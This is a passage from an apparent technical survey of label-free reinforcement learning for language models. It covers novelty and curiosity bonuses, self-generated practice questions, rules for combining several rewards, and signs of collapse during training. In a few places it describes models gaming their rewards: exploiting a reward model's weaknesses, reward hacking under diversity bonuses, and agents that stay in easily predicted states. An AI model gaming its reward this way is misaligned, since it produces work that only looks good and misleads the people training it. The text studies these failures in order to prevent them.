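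|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| TTRL | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 12.1 / 27.0 | 11.1 / 34.8 |
| EVOL-RL | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 |

Here novelty accounted for most of the gain over TTRL on AIME 2024 and about half of it on AIME 2025. It mattered less when the model trained on the AIME 2024 problems. Removing novelty then lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 42.0 to 37.4 percent, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 27.8 percent, close to the model's starting score. The parts also interact in ways that are hard to predict. In the same setting, removing both the entropy bonus and the higher clipping limit hurt performance on AIME 2025 less than removing either one alone.

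The clearest evidence for keeping variety comes from problems on which the majority answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of these problems for which at least one other rollout was correct. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, it fell from 45.1 to 38.3 percent with TTRL and rose from 45.3 to 55.5 percent with EVOL-RL. If a trainer buys correct answers for such problems, more of them will therefore have a correct rollout to reinforce with EVOL-RL. By step 105, the majority may have been wrong on different problems under the two methods, so the comparison does not isolate how well each preserved a particular correct answer.

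A theorem in the paper shows why variety need not reduce accuracy. Once all of a policy's answers are correct, the accuracy reward is the same whether the policy uses one method of solution or several, so a small enough bonus for variety favours using them all. The theorem assumes that the trainer knows which answers are correct. When a vote selects a wrong answer, the same bonus rewards the policy for finding more ways to reach it.

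### Novelty combined with human preferences

Training on human preferences narrows a model's output too, and in writing, variety is often valuable in itself. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced CD-RLHF, a method that adds a curiosity bonus to the score of a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

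The curiosity bonus is a prediction error, like the one used for agents in Doom and Super Mario Bros. A small network receives a representation of the text so far and the next token, and predicts the representation of the text after that token is added. The larger the error, the larger the bonus. As training continues, the network learns to predict the common cases, so their bonuses shrink. A token gets no bonus if it was the policy's most likely choice, which leaves about a fifth of the tokens eligible.

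The researchers tested four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on TL;DR, a set of online posts to summarise, and on UltraFeedback, a set of general requests. People provided the preferences in TL;DR, while GPT-4 provided those in UltraFeedback. In the results below, diversity is the share of distinct word sequences among ten answers to the same prompt. Quality is the reward model's score, which has no fixed scale.

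| Training on TL;DR | Gemma-2B diversity | Gemma-2B quality | Gemma-7B diversity | Gemma-7B quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 0.40 | −0.52 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Plus preferences | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 2.02 |
| Plus preferences and curiosity | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 2.02 |

The curiosity reward raised diversity without lowering quality, but it recovered only 37 percent of the diversity lost to preference training in the 2-billion-parameter model and 8 percent in the larger one. Results were similar on UltraFeedback, where quality changed little and some models became more varied than they had been before preference training.

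The quality score comes from the same reward model that guided the training, so it could be too high if the policy learned to exploit that model's weaknesses. The results on MT-Bench, a separate test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, are more reassuring. All four models trained on UltraFeedback scored 0.10 to 0.47 points higher with curiosity. The evidence that readers notice the added variety is weaker. When GPT-4 compared sets of TL;DR summaries for diversity, it preferred the curiosity version in 46 to 58 percent of cases, and the human comparison covered only 25 prompts per dataset.

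Extending the curiosity bonus to every token left the diversity of Gemma-2B's summaries about the same, while quality fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

### Surprise, noise and curiosity

A surprise bonus does not separate original ideas from gibberish. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, text made of randomly chosen tokens has an average surprise of at least 11.9, many times that of an ordinary solution. If surprise were the only reward, random text would be close to the best possible output. CDE's cap limits the damage, but with the settings above, a wrong answer full of random tokens still gets −0.67, the same as a careful wrong attempt with a surprise of 0.33. Curiosity alone made both of Zhang, Yao and colleagues' models worse because only the main reward separates good novelty from bad.

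Rewarding prediction error has a different weakness. It can draw a model towards noise, as Schmidhuber illustrated with his blue boxes. Text generation partly avoids this because, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues point out, adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The only randomness is in which token the policy picks, and CD-RLHF gives that token to the network before it predicts. The remaining errors therefore come from the limits of a small network. Rewarding them may still favour text that is merely odd.

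Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling such bonuses curiosity at all. Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors, and their definition follows the tradition he helped to found. They set out five criteria:

1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during an episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
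4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's context window.
5. In open-ended work, the system itself chooses what to investigate.

The first four steps define a curious agent, and the fifth applies only when nobody has specified the question. By this standard, CDE's surprise bonus and CoVo fail at the first step because they measure the model's own output, which can be improbable without revealing anything about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such methods help widen a search, but call this varied sampling rather than curiosity.

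Three systems come closer. WorldLLM keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation and seeks out events that those hypotheses predict badly. SENSEI learns a model of its environment and explores where that model is most uncertain. AutoDiscovery prompts a language model to rate its belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and directs its search toward the largest changes. None fully meets the fifth criterion, though AutoDiscovery chooses its own questions within the datasets people supply.

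The criteria also distinguish among methods that the paper does not discuss. EVOL-RL fails the first criterion for the same reason as CoVo. CD-RLHF has a predictor that learns from experience, but it predicts a representation of the policy's own text. CDE's value heads come closer to meeting the criteria because they predict whether an answer will match an answer key, which is outside the policy. CARE, the method for buying labels during training, may be closer still, because its networks predict where the votes are wrong and learn from each bought answer. However, it chooses the labels expected to change the update most, rather than those expected to most improve its own predictions.

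Part of the dispute comes from a difference in timescale. Amayuelas and colleagues are mainly concerned with deployed agents, whose weights no longer change, so they require learning within a single episode. During training, the weights change at every step, and a method can meet the intent of the second and fourth criteria over the whole run. The objection to the prediction target still applies. It suggests that trainers try to find where the outside reward would be surprising, as well as make the answers more varied.

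WorldLLM's results also complicate the case for Schmidhuber's later approach of rewarding improvement in prediction. Plain prediction error worked best in WorldLLM because improvement was difficult to estimate.

### Questions at the edge of the model's ability

Curiosity can also guide the choice of problems. R-Zero, for example, favours questions on which the solver's answers agree about half the time. The idea resembles Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, in which a learner invents its own problems. If a program could check the answers, questions of medium difficulty would give the most varied rewards, because the variance for a success rate of $p$ would be $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent.

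R-Zero has no such program and instead measures agreement among the model's answers. A question can split the votes because it is hard, but also because it is ambiguous or has no answer. Practice may never resolve an ambiguous question, so it can keep earning a high reward, much as white noise keeps rewarding an agent that seeks prediction errors.

The answers used as training labels become less reliable as the questions get harder. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels falls from 79 to 63 percent. In VisPlay, which applies a similar method to questions about images, accuracy falls from an estimated 72 to 61 percent over three rounds.

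Another weakness, according to *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), is that difficulty does not show what the solver is bad at, so the question writer can add more story text without testing a new skill. In their method, DiagEvo, a separate model compares a solution that agrees with the vote to one that disagrees, and records where the reasoning first differs. Later questions target the most common causes of disagreement.

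DiagEvo also filters out questions with two strong rival answers. Suppose eight rollouts split four to four on one question, while on another, four agree and the other four all give different answers. The leading answer has 50 percent support in both cases, so R-Zero's reward treats the two questions alike. Requiring the leading answer to have at least twice as many votes as the runner-up would keep only the second question, whose label is less likely to change with a few more rollouts.

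| Average on nine benchmarks (%) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.8 | 50.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.9 | 53.8 |
| DiagEvo | 53.5 | 57.4 |

DiagEvo achieved these scores with the help of a 4-billion-parameter diagnosing model that had already been trained to follow instructions, which R-Zero did not have. When the majority vote is wrong, the comparison treats the correct solution as the failure, and the diagnosis may record a correct step as the cause. The method also marks a weakness as mastered when the solver's answers agree, even if they are wrong.

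A program can supply the missing check for some kinds of question. Absolute Zero, which Yu, Liang and colleagues used as a baseline, has the model write coding tasks and runs Python to check the answers. For questions about images, *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* describes a system that converts an image into a structured description, then uses templates to write questions and compute their answers from it. These answers don't depend on a vote, but they are only as accurate as the description, which a trained model produces.

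## Setting the weights when several rewards score the same answer

An answer key, a majority vote and a curiosity bonus can all score the same rollout. GRPO needs one advantage per rollout, so the trainer has to combine the scores. The rule for combining them can reverse which answers the update makes more likely.

| Rule | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds the rewards, each multiplied by a fixed weight | Correct answers stay ahead only if the weighted bonuses differ by less than the main rewards |
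| Gate | Pays the bonus only to answers that pass a test, such as being correct | The bonus can't lift an answer that fails the test above one that passes |
| Separate normalization | Divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding | No reward dominates just because its numbers are larger |
| Schedule | Changes the weights according to the training step | The bonus ends at a known step, if its weight reaches zero |
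| Reliability weights | Changes the weights according to how accurate the self-reward has been | Nothing on its own, since everything depends on the measurement |
| Potential-based shaping | Pays for progress along the way and takes the total back by the end | The best policy stays the same |

### A language-model critic with a fixed weight

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) give an early example of the weighted sum in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*. Reinforcement learning on text usually gives one reward at the end of an answer, without indicating which words earned it. They added a frozen critic that marked good and bad phrases. In a film review, the critic gave +1 to each word of "breathtaking visuals" and −1 to each word of "story falls flat". They gave the outside reward a weight of 1 and the critic's marks a weight of 0.1 to 0.5, depending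 on the task.

The outside reward for one task was a toxicity score. With GPT-2 as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, 0.8 percent of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, compared with 2.6 percent for the outside reward alone. With Llama 2 in both roles, the figures were 3.7 percent and 12.5 percent. Five raters also preferred the method's summaries in a comparison on 200 posts. Placing marks at random at the same rate did not help, so the critic's choice of phrases mattered.

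The fixed weight limits the reward for each word, but not the total. In the sentiment task, the weight was 0.2 and the review above had an outside reward of −2, so ten more words of praise would have added 2 points and offset that penalty. Cao and colleagues also warn that a policy's answers become harder for a frozen critic to evaluate as the policy improves.

### One group under three rules

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. Suppose that 12 is correct, that matching the answer key gives a reward of 1, and that the trainer adds a bonus for rare answers. The bonus is $-\log(N/G)$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts with the same answer, $G$ is the group size and log is the natural logarithm. The table gives the advantages when the bonus has a weight of 1.

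| Final answer | Rollouts | Bonus | Sum | Gate | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 5 | 0.47 | −0.26 | +0.77 | +0.05 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.39 | −0.65 | −1.29 | −0.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.08 | +2.61 | −1.29 | +0.71 |

The sum ranks the wrong answer 9 first, with a total reward of 2.08 against 1.47 for the correct answer, 12, and gives the correct rollouts a negative advantage. The gate ranks 12 first again. If 15 were correct instead, its advantage would be +1.40 under the sum and +1.73 under the gate, while the wrong answer 9 would get +1.05 under the sum and −0.58 under the gate.

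Lowering the weight below $1/\log 5$, or about 0.62, would also fix the order here by putting the answer 12 ahead of 9, but that limit changes with the group.

The sum does so badly partly because the two rewards offset each other. The answer key gives a higher score to the common answer and the bonus gives a higher score to the rare ones, so the standard deviation falls from 0.48 for the answer key alone to 0.21 for the sum. Dividing by this smaller number magnifies the remaining differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, avoids this problem by normalizing each reward separately.

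Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, introduced that form of normalization to stop GRPO from discarding information. Suppose a group has two rollouts, and two rewards each pay 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second difference reflects success on both rewards. GDPO instead computes

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

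where $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for rollout $i$ and $w_k$ is its weight, and then rescales the result across the batch. On a test of calling software tools, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 30.2 percent with GRPO to 32.8 percent. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3 to 80.7 percent.

Normalizing the rewards separately makes them comparable in size, but it does not make one more important than the other. In the last column of the table, 9 still ranks above the correct answer.

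### When a gate works better than a smaller weight

Liu and colleagues tested whether lowering one reward's weight makes a model prioritize the other. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. They then added a gate so that only correct answers could receive the length reward.

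| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy (%) | Answers over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Only combining a gate with separate normalization left the model more accurate than before training. Both rewards in this experiment came from outside the policy, but the same problem can arise with a self-reward, because it is often easier for a model to become more confident or more varied than to become correct.

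*ExTra* (2026) rewards curiosity by adding a novelty bonus to the advantage after GRPO's normalization, and it sets the bonus to zero for wrong answers. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, a wrong answer therefore can't get a higher advantage than a correct one, whatever the bonus's weight. In a group with only correct answers, where GRPO alone would give no signal, the bonus favours the more unusual solutions. In a group with only wrong answers, no answer gets a reward.

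The bonus has to differ between solutions that reach the same answer. A gated bonus for rare final answers does nothing in the eight-rollout example, because every correct rollout ends in 12 and gets the same bonus. The gated bonus also doesn't help on problems that the policy never solves, which need exploration most.

Experiments support limiting the bonus in this way. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) compared giving a diversity bonus to correct answers only, to all answers, and to errors only, and found that limiting it to correct answers reduced reward hacking. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), a plain entropy bonus helped on the Countdown puzzle but did worse than ordinary GRPO on MATH-500. Countdown puzzles can have many correct solutions, so variety does less harm there. The method that paper proposes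 treats correct and incorrect answers differently.

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only when an answer's quality score passes a threshold set for each prompt. How well this works depends on how accurately the scorer judges quality.

### How strong the exploration has to be

Without a trusted gate, the strength of the bonus determines whether the policy stays varied. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) modelled how the probabilities of the answers to a single problem change during training on agreement. Only policies that have collapsed onto one answer are stable when exploration strength is below a lower boundary, and only policies spread over many answers are stable when it is above an upper boundary. Between the boundaries, both kinds can be stable, and the starting policy determines which one training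 reaches.

The clearest case has $n$ possible answers. The reward is the chance that another rollout agrees, and an exploration term of strength $c$ pulls the policy toward giving every answer the same probability. The lower boundary is $1/n$ and the upper one is $n/(4(n-1))$, or 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers. Suppose the leading answer starts with a probability $M$ below one half and the others share the rest equally. Between the boundaries, the policy spreads out only if

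$$c > \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With ten answers and an exploration strength of 0.2, a leading answer that starts at 20 percent loses its lead, because a strength of 0.18 is enough to keep it from dominating. One that starts at 40 percent keeps its lead, because stopping it would take 0.27. Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration early in training. The boundaries also depend on the reward. For a majority vote among 16 rollouts, they are 0.36 and 0.77, so a setting that works with one reward can fail with another.

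Some common precautions do little to prevent collapse in this model. A higher sampling temperature changes how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does. TTRL's KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.001, less than 1/300 of the lower boundary for the vote, though the comparison is rough.

### Adding the bonus before or after GRPO's division

Hwang and Hwang also studied the bonus for rare answers from the eight-rollout example, with a majority vote in place of the answer key. Suppose the policy has nearly collapsed, so that $G-1$ rollouts give the leading answer and one gives another. If the bonus has weight $c$, the rewards are

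$$\text{leading answer: } 1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}, \qquad \text{other answer: } c\log G$$

The other answer has the higher reward when the weight $c$ exceeds $1/\log(G-1)$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't affect this threshold, because with only two different rewards in the group, the advantages depend on which one is higher and not on how far apart they are.

If the trainer adds the bonus after the division, the bonus has to offset a much larger penalty, because the division magnifies the vote's effect but not the bonus. In a group of eight, the vote alone gives the lone rollout an advantage of −2.65. The table shows the weights needed for free-form answers.

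| Where the bonus enters | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the division | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| After, to keep a varied policy from collapsing | 1.38 | 0.94 |
| After, to reopen a collapsed policy | 1.55 | 1.53 |

A varied policy therefore needs a bonus two to three times larger after the division than before it. For a collapsed policy, the ratio is higher and grows with group size.

A bonus just above the first threshold limits how dominant one answer can become. With eight rollouts, a weight of 0.6 and no repeats among the other answers, the leading answer gains probability when it appears two to five times and loses probability when it appears six or seven times.

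### The test on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems for 200 steps, with groups of eight. They used the correct answers to choose the problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on about half of them, which makes the test harder for voting than an ordinary benchmark. The last column gives accuracy when a separate model that grades reasoning steps picks one of 32 answers.

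| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Picked from 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| Vote only | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Vote, bonus of 0.6 before the division | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |
| Vote, bonus of 0.6 after the division | 48.7 | 57.2 | 52.8 |

The placement of the bonus mattered as the theory predicted. Without a bonus, the policy collapsed on 73 percent of the problems counted. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to less than 1 percent, but adding the same bonus after the division left the rate at 72 percent. In runs with other weights, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it.

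The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered pass@1 by almost 12 points compared with voting alone. Most of that loss came from the model giving its favoured answer less often. A 32-rollout vote was about equally accurate with the bonus (51.8 percent) and without it (50.4 percent).

Adding the bonus helps if users have a good way to choose among many answers, but the vote alone is better if they take a single answer. On these problems, choosing among the untrained model's answers worked best.

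Increasing the weight further is risky. At 0.8, one of three runs stopped producing usable answers, and pass@1 in the other two averaged 24.3 percent.

### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

Suppose a model is more likely to answer 12 than 15, but 15 is correct. Before 15 could become the more likely answer, the two would have to become equally likely. A bonus that depends only on how common an answer is would then give both the same update, so they would stay equally likely. Hwang and Hwang prove that no such rule, including an entropy bonus or a pull toward equal probabilities, can change how the answers rank by probability.

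The proof covers the average update on one problem. In real training, chance and updates from other problems can change the order of the answers, but there is no reason to expect these changes to favour the correct one. In the MATH-500 runs with the bonus, 14.7 percent of the wrong majority answers became right and 16.6 percent of the right ones became wrong.

Correcting the majority answer requires a signal that scores 15 differently from 12, such as an answer key, a tool or a reliable judge. Until such a signal is available, exploration can only keep 15 among the rollouts.

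### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Some added rewards can guide a policy without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for rewards of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after an action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. The potential $\Phi$ can be any score of how promising a situation is. For a language model, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and $\gamma$ is usually 1.

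The guarantee holds because each added reward is a change in potential, and the intermediate potentials cancel when the changes are summed. Suppose a judge gives the bare prompt a potential of 0.3, and scores one solution 0.6 after its first step and 0.2 after its second. The potential of a finished answer is always 0. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this condition for tasks of finite length. The added rewards are then +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, which sum to −0.3. A solution that scores 0.9 and then 0.8 gets +0.6, −0.1 and −0.8, which also sum to −0.3. Every answer to the prompt gets the same total, however wrong the judge is, so only the outside reward can rank the finished answers.

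Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how valuable each situation is. Bad estimates can delay learning, but they do not change the learner's objective.

For language models, this means shaping has no effect under ordinary GRPO with one reward per rollout, because it adds the same amount to every rollout and GRPO subtracts the average. It can help only when the algorithm assigns credit to individual tokens or steps. Shaping also cannot replace a missing outside reward. Without one, every answer to a problem is equally good under the original objective, and shaping doesn't change that.

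*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the theorem to an agent that follows a list of subgoals. The potential is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, of how close the agent is to finishing its current subgoal. In a three-state example, the best policy stayed the same even when the potentials were up to 20 times as large as the main reward. The paper's only training experiment ran without shaping because the scoring would have taken too long, so it provides no evidence that shaping speeds up learning.

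Their proof also has a gap. The formula scores the situations before and after an action against the same subgoal, so the terms no longer cancel when the agent moves on to the next subgoal. If finishing a subgoal raises the score from 0 to 1 and the next subgoal starts at 0, the agent keeps the 1 point. It could then earn points by completing subgoals that do not help with the task. Scoring the later situation against the new subgoal would close the gap.

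Most self-rewards do not qualify for the guarantee. A majority vote, a confidence score or a judge's grade applies to the finished answer and differs from one answer to another, and no later reward cancels it. Curiosity bonuses and the critic's marks in Cao and colleagues' method have the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that a bonus paid at every step can favour longer attempts. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that does not qualify for the guarantee can make a worse policy score highest.

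If the score used as the potential changes along with the policy, the guarantee holds only if the added rewards still cancel. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses predictions of answer length as the potential, therefore recommends keeping the predictor fixed during training.

### When reducing the weight makes no difference

A reward can resemble potential-based shaping and still ruin training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) trained Qwen3 agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Success earned 10 points. At each step, the agent also predicted its next observation and received an added reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. Over a whole attempt, these added rewards could raise or lower the total by at most 0.1 points.

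Every run that kept this reward with GRPO's usual normalization collapsed. On the household tasks, the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to nearly zero, because the agents had learned to stay in situations that were easy to predict. The main cause was the normalization, although the guarantee also did not apply because the potential scored the policy's own predictions.

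When every attempt in a group fails, the added reward is the only source of differences. If $\lambda$ is its weight and $s_i$ is its unweighted value for attempt $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \mathrm{mean}(\lambda s)}{\mathrm{std}(\lambda s)} = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

If every answer is wrong, the weight on a bonus for rare answers cancels when the advantages are normalized. In the eight-rollout example, if 12, 15 and 9 are all incorrect, the rollouts ending in those answers get advantages of −0.73, +0.82 and +2.00, whether the bonus has a weight of 1 or 0.001.

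Wang confirmed this with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which led to final success rates of 1, 0 and 1 percent. Gradually reducing the weight did not prevent collapse either. The only schedule that prevented it removed the reward completely at an early stage, while performance was still improving.

Removing the division by the standard deviation only brought the agents back to the level reached by training without the added reward. This remedy can also fail, as in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, where the model trained without the division never learned the required format. A gate avoids the problem in groups where every attempt fails, because it gives no bonus there.

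### HyTuning

HyTuning, from Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, combines a self-certainty reward with supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce verified solutions. It was designed for fields such as cybersecurity and finance, where verified solutions are scarce. The balance depends on whether the policy becomes more confident in its final answer as its reasoning proceeds:

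$$P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\!\big(0,\ \log p(\hat y \mid q, o_{\le t}) - \log p(\hat y \mid q, o_{\le t-1})\big), \qquad w = \alpha\,(1-e^{-\tau P})$$

Here $p(\hat y \mid q, o_{\le t})$ is the probability that the policy gives its final answer $\hat y$ after seeing the question $q$ and the first $t$ of its $T$ reasoning steps. The constant $\alpha$ sets the maximum weight, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight rises. The self-certainty objective gets the weight $w$ and the supervised objective gets $1-w$.

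Suppose $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are both 1, and the probability of the final answer rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8 over three steps. Each step doubles the probability, so $P$ is 0.69 and the two objectives get equal weight. If the probability stays at 0.8, $P$ is zero and only the supervised objective counts.

The measure ignores falls in confidence, so it can count indecision as progress. If the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.8, back to 0.1 and up to 0.8 again, $P$ is 1.39 and the self-certainty weight rises to 0.75. When four experts rated the reasoning, solutions that poorly supported their conclusions were concentrated among the low scores, but a higher score did not consistently mean better reasoning. Ma and colleagues therefore use a curve that levels off at high values.

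They trained Qwen2.5-3B with 100 verified solutions and 3,000 unlabelled questions, and averaged accuracy over three cybersecurity tests and MMLU.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Supervised, 100 solutions | 47.8 |
| Self-certainty, 3,000 questions | 49.4 |
| HyTuning, both | 54.1 |
| HyTuning, all available solutions | 56.7 |
| GRPO with an answer key, all available labels | 57.0 |

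HyTuning used both sets of data, while each of the two simpler methods used only one, so part of its lead may come from having more data. A fairer comparison is with a version that gave the two objectives equal weight on the same data. That version did worse on average than one without the supervised objective, which suggests the balance mattered. A version that used self-certainty itself to set the balance came closer to the full method and matched it on MMLU.

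The adaptive weight affects only a small part of the training. It applies to the questions with verified solutions and to a random 5 percent of the unlabelled ones, which receive artificial targets as noise. On the other unlabelled questions, self-certainty is the only reward, and nothing reduces its weight when the reasoning is poor. The final model was still wrong on 4 of its 25 most confident answers in a 500-question cybersecurity test.

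### Which weights respond to measured reliability

Of the methods below, only CARE is adaptive in the sense of checking its self-reward against outside answers during training.

| Method | What determines the weight | Checked against outside answers during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' critic | A fixed setting | No |
| CDE | The training step | No |
| *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* | The training step | No |
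| *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* | The stage of training | No |
| CREAM | Agreement with an earlier version of the model | No |
| HyTuning | How the policy's confidence grows during its reasoning | No |
| CARE | The estimated chance that a vote is right, learned from purchased answers | Yes |

A schedule can work well, as CDE's capped and gradually reduced curiosity bonus did, but it will not adjust if the self-reward becomes unreliable halfway through training. CREAM and HyTuning respond to the model's behaviour, so they can catch some errors without labels. Neither can detect a mistake that the model makes consistently and with growing confidence.

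A reliability weight also has to be applied at the right step. If a vote is the only reward on a problem, multiplying that reward by 0.8 has no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the factor. CARE avoids this by applying the weight to the advantages instead.

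## Monitoring the run and judging the trained model

A self-reward that is reliable at the start can become unreliable during training. Its value usually keeps rising even then, so the trainer needs measurements other than the reward to notice the change. The trainer later needs fair comparisons to tell whether the self-reward helped.

### The rise and fall of label-free training

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes, its accuracy at first kept up with the accuracy from training on correct answers, then fell. The run used about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward kept rising, although a shrinking share of the rollouts received the right reward.

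The researchers tested whether better settings would prevent the fall by varying the temperature, the KL penalty, the number of rollouts and the number of problems per update for five self-rewards. Nearly every run eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings for the majority vote, the policy still collapsed around step 1,000, after about four passes over the problems.

The update schedule and the number of rollouts strongly affected when training collapsed. Training was most stable with one update per batch of 64 problems. With a separate update for each problem in the batch, it collapsed within 20 steps, because the later updates used rollouts and rewards from an earlier version of the policy. Runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass. Extra rollouts can make a vote more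 accurate, but here they also strengthened the push toward the majority answer.

The starting model mattered too. With the same reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while more than 80 percent of the rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stayed correct throughout. Smaller models lasted longer than larger ones in both size comparisons. The step at which a published run stopped is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training a different model.

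### What each failure looks like

| Self-reward | Typical sign in mathematics | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Very short answers | Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer |
| Token entropy, average log-probability | Repeated text | Predictable tokens improve the average |
| Majority vote, self-certainty | A slow decline in accuracy | The policy settles on its preferred answers, including wrong ones |

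The slow decline is the easiest to miss. A majority vote rewards only the final answer, so a solution can stay readable and well organised while that answer gets worse.

The signs of failure are less consistent for code. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, rewarding self-certainty, which fails slowly in mathematics, soon shortened the answers. When token entropy was the reward, answers grew to about 8,100 tokens, just below the limit of 8,192, with sixteen rollouts per problem, but shrank to under 1,400 with eight or twelve. A trainer should therefore watch for any large change in length, whichever reward is in use.

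Over the first 100 steps, the repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030 with the four confidence rewards, but only to 0.002 with test cases. A measure of how often the model used words associated with reasoning fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3 with the confidence rewards, and to 11.4 with test cases.

### Why small problem sets are safer

He and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training with a majority vote remained stable on 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and the runs on 512 always did. They tested no sizes between 128 and 512, so the boundary could be anywhere in that range.

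The policy trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, so repetition alone can't explain the collapse. The researchers suggest that on a small set the policy mostly memorises answers to particular problems, without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

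This helps explain why training on a small test set, as TTRL does, is safer than label-free training on a large collection. When the researchers trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose on both those problems and AIME 2024, and did not collapse on either.

A stable run can still leave the policy with wrong answers. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems for which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the training votes was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved. That is useful if the aim is general improvement, but not if someone needs answers to those 32 problems. Lin and colleagues' results for individual problems point to the same risk.

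A small training set offers less protection with other rewards. Jin and colleagues trained a model on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench version 5 and tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy declined more slowly than in training on the larger collection, but with self-certainty as the reward it still fell from 16 to 10 percent.

### A theory of collective collapse

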